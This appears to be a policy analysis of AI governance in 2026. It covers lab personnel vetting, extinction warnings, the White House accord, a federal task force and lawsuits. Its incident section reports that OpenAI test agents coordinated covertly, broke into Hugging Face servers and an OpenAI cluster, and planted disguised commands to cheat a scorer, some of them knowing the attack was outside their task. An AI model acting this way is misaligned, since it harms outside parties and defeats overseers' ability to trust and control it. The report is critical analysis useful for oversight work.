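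A second employee tests whether unreleased models can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The tester may receive controlled information during a test, so the company also reviews the tester's "substantive contacts", a standard taken from the ITAR. The review covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, financial or business ties, and other signs that the tester might pass on technology.

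Passing the review does not remove the need for an export licence. The EAR let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without one, but have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The company would have to apply separately for each Chinese tester and include a résumé, which officials would assess for the risk of diversion. The tester could not do the controlled work until officials decided.

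The ITAR's policy of denial for Chinese nationals is a harder obstacle, because the company often cannot tell before a test which rules will cover the model's answer. Just Security therefore expects labs to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests, but not to bar them from general use of the models.

A third employee can copy the raw weights or turn off the model's safeguards. For this person, Just Security suggests a detailed questionnaire, continued checks after hiring, and the criteria that officials use in clearance decisions, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. The company would apply these measures to American citizens too. Because weights are no longer on BIS's control list, the vetting would be largely voluntary, and self-certification worked badly in the healthcare and defence systems that RAND studied.

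Judging people by their contacts may also partly mean judging them by nationality. A researcher who phones parents in Chengdu every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If reviewers hold those calls against the researcher, they will exclude many of the same people as a nationality ban would, but if they disregard family, they will miss one way a foreign service could apply pressure. Just Security argues that contacts and conduct should decide each case, but a published standard would have to specify how much weight to give ordinary family ties.

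Labs have already adopted parts of this approach. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that they did almost no background checks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that found them doing much more. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks, and it has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices into areas with different access rules. Meta keeps its superintelligence lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Most of these details come from the companies or people familiar with their plans, so we cannot tell from them how well the measures work.

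### What government help could add

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop security partnerships with willing companies. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things these partnerships "may include", so agencies can form a partnership without offering help with vetting.

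Such help could still be valuable. A private investigator can check a candidate's degrees, debts and court records, but only the government can compare the candidate's name with secret intelligence about foreign spies. Constantin notes that Anthropic told investors it expects to be a target of people seeking jobs under false identities. Government records might expose some of these applicants. Former officials also see a need for more help from the agencies. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

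Government help might also ease a problem with the law in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that orders a background report from an outside investigator must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The candidate can then ask for a copy, so a spy could learn what had aroused suspicion. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act's requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

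Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about what the candidate may have access to. Congress could also override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the law's other protections in place. Either solution has a drawback for honest candidates. With a copy of the report, a candidate can point out mistakes, such as an investigator confusing two people with the same name. A lab that received only a recommendation could not explain or correct the mistake, and would probably reject the candidate to be safe.

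No agency had publicly described a vetting service for AI labs by December 8, two months after the deadline. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the NSA said that day it was working with the labs to defend them against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The statement did not mention vetting. In it, the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology, and the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) describes the statement as an apparent response to reports about the cryptography restrictions. The statement is evidence of cooperation on security, but only weak evidence that agencies have carried out this part of NSPM-11. Agencies may be helping with vetting in secret.

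### What insider cases suggest about vetting

The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI shows a possible weakness in vetting staff by their access to models. According to the criminal complaint, as described in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government.

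The accused engineer, a Saudi national who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, allegedly had no authority to enter the room or take part in meetings there. Prosecutors say that cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, and that OpenAI's security staff later found a similar recorder in the engineer's bag. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. If true, the allegations would fit spying for a company or for personal reasons as well as for a state.

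Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* identifies the accused as a member of a product team. Under Just Security's system, a product engineer without access to unreleased models would probably get only the lightest check. But a recorder in the right room could capture research secrets without any access to a model, so labs would have to consider which rooms people can enter as well as which files they can open. A ban on foreign employees would have excluded this engineer, but it would also have excluded foreign employees who had done nothing wrong, so one unproven case is a poor argument for it.

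Clearances do not reliably prevent betrayal either. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he took documents from the NSA. Anne Neuberger, who was the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that it had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". Such cases cannot show whether cleared staff betray secrets less often than vetted lab employees do, because some thefts go undetected and labs do not publish comparable records.

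After the Snowden leaks, the NSA put more effort into controlling what staff could do after passing their checks. It required two people for risky actions, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and ordered independent audits. A lab can adopt all of these measures without government clearances and apply them to both American and foreign employees. They would be most useful for the few people who can copy model weights, since requiring a second person's approval can stop a theft that no background check predicted.

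## September 2026: how warnings of catastrophe are given dates

Background checks and two-person approval protect an AI lab from people, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, intruded on its network and broke into another company. By September, researchers at leading labs were telling the public that future AI might kill everyone, and campaigners and some legislators wanted governments to act before it was too late.

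### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and agents stuck on these caused most of the trouble.

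OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

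About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the program. OpenAI's version of it did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

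METR's investigation covered only part of the incident, mostly the week of July 7 to 13. The investigators had so many records that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Coxon's resignation and the risk estimates

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

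Lab staff had given similar warnings before. Fortune counted at least five safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. But Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. According to Fortune, one explanation is that the Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example of AI doing what would be a crime if a human did it.

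Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a higher estimate in October. His *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He doesn't claim that the figure is precise, and it reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain unsettled.

These warnings concern future systems. Gaydio, a British radio station, quoted Hubinger as saying "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. SiliconANGLE noted that no lab had announced a working system that does this. People use four arguments to turn such a warning into a policy deadline: forecasts of what AI will be able to do, incidents they read as warnings, the irreversibility of a catastrophe, and the authority of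 insiders.

### Forecasts of capability

The argument from forecasts is that dangerous AI will exist by a certain year, so the rules must be in place before then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on "super-intelligent" models, meaning those that exceed human abilities. Such a ban is urgent only if somebody might soon build such a model, so setting a deadline for the ban would require a forecast. Irving writes that human actions "over the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome".

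Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different things. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports an estimate by Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, gave estimates in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Irving gave his own dates to Tom Reed in a podcast interview recorded in June.

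| Who, and when asked | What they were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028, provisionally |
| Irving, June 2026 | Full superintelligence | Two to three years, but possibly 10 to 20 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
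| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median), assuming it happens this century |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median), on the same assumption |

Legg and the expert panel could both be right. AI could match ordinary people at most mental tasks in 2027 and still be worse than the best professionals in a few occupations for many years. A legislator who wants to set a deadline therefore has to decide which ability is dangerous, because AI that can take over a lab's computers may arrive long before AI that beats the best lawyers, accountants and architects.

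Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. In its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

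Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own in October, according to Decrypt, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The difference between the two labs may be real, or it may come from how they measure progress. METR's finding is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously, but it comes from one company and from tasks with clear goals.

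### Which forecasters have been too slow

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everybody had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

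Some detailed forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the jump to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75 percent from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would push these dates back unless AI speeds up the research.

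This record is a reason to doubt the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050, since superforecasters and experts both underestimated recent progress. It also suggests adding some time to the dates company leaders give. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because someone can forecast test scores or revenue well over 18 months without understanding an intelligence explosion. Newport, a sceptic, remembers a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

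Some people set the deadline by the earliest date they cannot rule out. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue for a rapid policy response on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. They were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would have been only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Preparing for the earliest date makes sense for precautions that take little effort, such as writing an emergency plan. The case for a more disruptive measure, such as stopping all training of new models, depends heavily on whether the chance of such AI arriving that early is 5 percent or 50 percent.

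### Incidents read as warnings

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and many others agreed. In September the UN-backed scientific panel on AI cited the incident when it said that safeguards were "unravelling". The next day, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. The campaigner Andrea Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that "instead of waiting for another warning shot, governments need to act now."

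The inference is that people have already lost control of AI on a small scale, so governments should act before it happens on a large one. This argument is strong for tests of hacking skills. The agents gained unauthorized access to real networks, and another lab could repeat the mistake next month. A rule requiring labs to isolate such tests properly would address a proven danger. OpenAI has promised stricter isolation, less internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

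The break-in is weaker evidence about extinction because the agents were trying to pass a test and OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. Human error also mattered. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on the message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July did not know how important that activity was.

One of METR's findings strengthens the case for acting before the next incident. The agents had studied ways to falsify the records of their work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained disguised commands. These were small trials meant to fool the scorer, but agents that wanted to deceive human investigators could use the same technique, so the next warning might be harder to notice. Still, no one can predict from a single incident when a worse one will come.

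### Irreversibility

Judge Warren used this argument in 1979, when he stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb because nobody could undo a nuclear war. The Commerce Department used it in 2025 to justify controls on the export of model weights.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe, now fears "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A guest commentary published by RUSI argues that people have only narrowly avoided nuclear disaster even with the weapons under human command, and cannot count on the same luck with a technology beyond their control.

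Irving explains why AI developers might not get a second chance. A developer whose experiment produces a weak model notices and tries again, but if the experiment produces a superhuman model with bad goals, the developer may not be able to correct it. Developers cannot use existing models to determine whether alignment methods will still work on superhuman ones, because existing models remain below human level in important respects.

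Irving gave Reed an example from his time at DeepMind. Around 2022 his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. The developers could fix Sparrow, but Irving worries that a move to superhuman ability would also take a model into unfamiliar territory, and that nobody could fix the result.

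This is a good reason not to demand proof of danger before taking precautions. Governments can also undo most restrictions, as Commerce did when it withdrew its June order against Anthropic after 18 days. Some harms from restrictions would last longer, such as researchers leaving the country or China taking the lead. But the fact that a catastrophe would be irreversible doesn't show when it might happen. Someone could have made the same argument in 2016 and could make it again in 2036. Christiano's words "in the very near term" are a separate forecast, which needs its own evidence.

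### The authority of insiders

*'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) is an article about American lawmakers who wanted AI rules before the November elections. The reasoning behind the quotation in its headline is that people who build AI know the danger best, so others should believe them when they say time is short. Axios's editors made the same argument, saying that the warnings were vague and impossible to verify, but that because AI company staff had seen unreleased models, "it seems reckless not to take them seriously".

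Insiders have better information about what the next models can do and how well their employers protect those models. Todd's results support listening to insiders on near-term progress. Christiano's warning carries some extra weight because it went against his earlier optimism.

Nobody has observed a superintelligent system, so a lab employee's estimate of extinction risk rests more on argument than on experience. People who study AI safety also tend to be those who were worried enough to choose it as a career. And insiders disagree. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, has written in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he is sceptical of existential risk and opposes pauses and bans on AI development.

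### What officials say they fear

Some politicians have taken up the extinction warnings. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Sanders called on senators to meet about the danger after Hubinger's post. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI.

Officials with power over AI companies mostly give other reasons for acting. Trump's June order on testing sets its threshold by cyber ability alone, and Commerce justified its order against Anthropic by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who responded for the British government that "these risks do not stop at national borders". British officials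 also pointed to Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Officials have practical reasons to cite cyberattacks and espionage when justifying oversight. Agencies can test whether a model finds software flaws, and courts are used to hearing about spies. These dangers also exist already, so officials can defend a near-term deadline without predicting superintelligence. But rules written for these dangers may not cover others. A company could keep foreign spies out and pass every test of hacking ability, and still lose control of a model that helps design its successors.

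### What a 10 percent risk implies about deadlines

Suppose the risk of extinction over ten years is 10 percent, the bottom of Hubinger's range, and is the same every year. The chance of surviving all ten years is then 0.9, so the chance of surviving any one year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. The risk is therefore about 1 percent a year and about 3 percent over three years.

The same calculation shows how much the period matters. Bensinger and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, once suggested a 10 percent chance over the next 20 years.

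| Total risk | Risk per year, if constant | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over 20 years | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% over ten years | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 50% over ten years | 6.7% | 18.8% |

The last row is one possible reading of Irving's estimate, although he did not say that the whole risk falls within ten years.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers, a mathematician who says he does not know how worried to be, points out that cutting the chance of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same reasoning, if the risk were 1 percent a year, a measure that removed all of it one year earlier would save over 80 million. That is a powerful reason to act soon, but it does not set a one-year deadline, because acting in the second year would still remove most of the risk over ten years.

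Setting a deadline also requires a premise about when the danger arrives or how long the remedy takes to prepare. Suppose instead that the entire 10 percent comes at the start of 2030, when a lab first switches on a superintelligent model. The risk in 2027 is then zero, but if the only effective safeguard takes three years to build, work must still begin at the start of that year. If it takes six months, work can begin in mid-2029. The deadlines are two and a half years apart, although the total risk is the same. Advocates of a particular date therefore need to say how long their proposed safeguard would take.

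### The sceptics' case

Sceptics object first to the numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or people losing control of society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the risk at 99 percent or more. Hinton once suggested 10 percent, said in April 2024 that he thought it was more than 50 percent, and in September 2026 called 10 percent "not unreasonable". Weather forecasters can check a 10 percent chance of rain against how often it rained on days with that forecast, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction that way.

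Irving can accept much of this. He chose 50 percent because he thinks the central questions are open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. Leaving AI alone also requires estimating that the risk is low enough to ignore, and nobody can verify that estimate either. This reply works well against people who are confident that AI is safe, but it is less useful for choosing between a mild precaution and a drastic one, since the right choice may depend on whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

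A second objection concerns the companies' motives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, and strict rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

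There are good replies to the charge of bad faith. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hinton and others had expressed similar fears for years before the share offering. Hubinger also said publicly that his employer had no plan for controlling its most important future product, which was unlikely to attract investors. According to TheWrap, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff keep building because they trust nobody else to act responsibly and so are "locked in a race to get there first". This suggests that the warnings are sincere, but they could still be wrong, and companies can still profit from rules that their staff honestly support.

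One objection to these warnings is that present harms should take priority. In 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, especially when resources are limited. It welcomed governments' move away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit. But it accepted that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached human intelligence. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (September 2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed whether existential fears overshadow immediate threats. The same month, Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* compared the alarm with the reaction to the pandemic.

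If Congress spends a year on superintelligence, it may neglect fraud, lost jobs or attacks on hospitals. But most of the progress that Todd measured came after Brookings argued for waiting, and Brookings's own condition for taking protective measures is now closer to being met. Some measures also help with both present harms and superintelligence. Isolating dangerous tests and reporting break-ins promptly, for example, would have helped Hugging Face in July. The two priorities conflict more over a ban or a long pause, which would require giving up much more and could give China an advantage if it did not stop too.

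## September to December 2026: the White House accord, the task force, Congress and the courts

President Trump responded to the September warnings with an agreement that no agency can enforce. Officials also set up a task force, a Commerce Department centre kept testing models, and two groups of plaintiffs sued. The table compares what each of these could do by early December.

| Measure | Who acts | Authority | Access | Penalty |
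|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies, their auditors and their boards | A voluntary promise | Whatever a company shows its auditor | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Four senior officials | The president's instructions and a charter | Incident reports, through a planned system | None of its own |
| Commerce Department testing | Government scientists | Agreements with developers | Models, before and after release | None |
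| California's lawsuit | The state and a judge | State law | Documents and testimony, if the case gets that far | Whatever the court orders |
| Nonprofit groups' lawsuit | Public Citizen, other groups and a judge | State law on unfair business practices | The same | Possibly an order to stop development |

### The accord of September 29

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign, and neither did Amazon, whose complaint about Fable had reportedly led to the June export order.

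Under the accord, a company that trains and releases frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Its engineers monitor the model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. They watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the model does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
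3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is structured like the rules for American public companies' accounts, but it lacks their public inspectors and criminal penalties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires these companies to have independent audit committees. It also created a public body to inspect the auditors, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts.

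On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The board committee would make it harder for executives to suppress such warnings, because staff could take them to independent directors. But the four layers do not include a report to the government or the public, so outsiders might never learn what the directors heard.

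Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

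### The dates set on December 3

The accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies on December 3. The White House published the deadlines that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
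| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

A company has to hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor could start work with nothing to measure the company against. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committee may review compliance in January without an auditor's findings, relying on what the company's own staff tell it.

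Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies must announce a process for monitoring how models behave in "critical areas", which nobody has defined. The companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards, so one could meet every date and still have weak controls in February. The White House also described the measures as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet.

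The outside audits are nevertheless the most promising part of the plan. RAND compared other industries and found that auditors in health care and defence discovered failures that the organisations had not reported. Those auditors checked compliance with rules that the organisations had not written, but AI companies will write their own standards and choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client. Publishing the standards and a summary of each audit would make lenient audits harder to hide.

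None of this applies to a company that did not sign. If the company in the earlier example, whose model finds software flaws, stayed outside the accord, it could release the model in January without a safety team or an auditor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so that term in the task force's name does not mean it deals only with AI that surpasses people. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

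Trump gave the task force the job of keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests. These aims can conflict. If a company reports that its newest model has escaped a test, the safest response might be to delay the model, which could reduce the American lead. The same four officials would have to weigh both aims, and they answer to a president who promised not to "stifle" the technology.

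The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure; biological and other dual-use dangers; and "model control and accountability". The part on model control could cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

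*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the White House's account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

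That system could be the task force's most useful product, if companies know what to report and how quickly. Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. In July, OpenAI began its investigation three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Reports from victims would therefore matter as much as reports from labs, and a private channel between six companies and the White House would miss them. Since December the task force has communicated with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This could help companies share warnings, but it gives outside victims no obvious way to report an incident.

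The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders of the task force then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They announced no penalty, but they and their colleagues have powers in their regular jobs. The Pentagon can drop a supplier, and Commerce can send another letter like the one that shut down Fable.

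Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission may have the most relevant power. It enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and has used that ban against companies that broke public promises about privacy and security. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the commission could bring a similar case. It would have more difficulty with a company that missed a date it had only said it would "aim" to meet.

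### The testing centre and the White House

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need for the move. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

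In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former government officials who knew about the discussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It said only that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned the report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

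Critics fear that political officials will influence decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

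Reporting to the White House changes the centre's legal position less than critics suggest, because the Commerce Secretary already served at the president's pleasure and CAISSI never had the independence of a court. The practical risk is that informal instructions leave fewer records. If Lutnick had overruled a test result through normal channels, his staff would probably have written something down that Congress could ask for, whereas a phone call from a White House aide might leave no record.

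The end of publication does more to weaken outside scrutiny. CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems by August, when Congress began asking why, so the October plan cannot have been the original cause. While the centre published its results, outside researchers could compare them with their own, whoever its staff reported to. Without publication, nobody outside can tell whether an official has changed a finding. No public evidence shows that anyone has, but such evidence would be hidden too while the reports are unpublished.

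The government could protect sensitive test methods and still publish how many models it examined, what kinds of danger it tested for and whether developers fixed the problems it found. Officials have also withheld the August framework for pre-release testing from the public. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish it.

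### Mandatory review and shutdown in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted compulsory measures, including review of advanced models and a guaranteed way to shut them down. Opponents blocked one such bill on September 29, the day of the accord. The proposals differ widely. Representative Lori Trahan presents her bipartisan FRONTIER Act as a way to move oversight to a civilian agency, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on "super-intelligent" models. A ban requires Congress to define the forbidden ability in advance, whereas an agency that reviews models has to decide case by case.

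Under the June order, the software-flaw company can refuse a test and release its model anyway. A mandatory review law would make refusal an offence, and the company might have to wait for approval before release. To survive a First Amendment challenge, the law would need the clear standards, prompt decisions and court review that Mark and Scher describe. A classified threshold would be a problem because a company cannot argue in court that it met a standard it has never seen.

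Congress would also have to choose when the review takes place. A review just before launch would come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing, such as the one that affected Hugging Face. To prevent those, an agency would have to inspect the test site before the developer switched on the agents. Inspectors would need to examine networks and access permissions, which requires different skills from measuring how well a model hacks.

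A duty to have a shutdown capability could mean several things. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can cut off all its customers within hours, but this does not stop the copies it runs for its own research. If an agent has broken into somebody else's servers, the developer also has to find what it left there, and may need the owner's permission to remove it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can shut down every copy.

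A useful law would therefore require developers to keep an inventory of running agents and their passwords, and to practise stopping them. It would also need to say who may order a shutdown. Requiring a company to be able to stop its own models is mainly a safety precaution. If an official can give the order, the government gains the power that Lutnick claimed in June, and Rozenshtein's demand for standards and a defined process applies. Congress could make this capability compulsory but require a judge's approval before the government orders a shutdown, except in an emergency lasting a few days.

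### The lawsuits

Lawsuits were another way to hold developers to account without waiting for Congress. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

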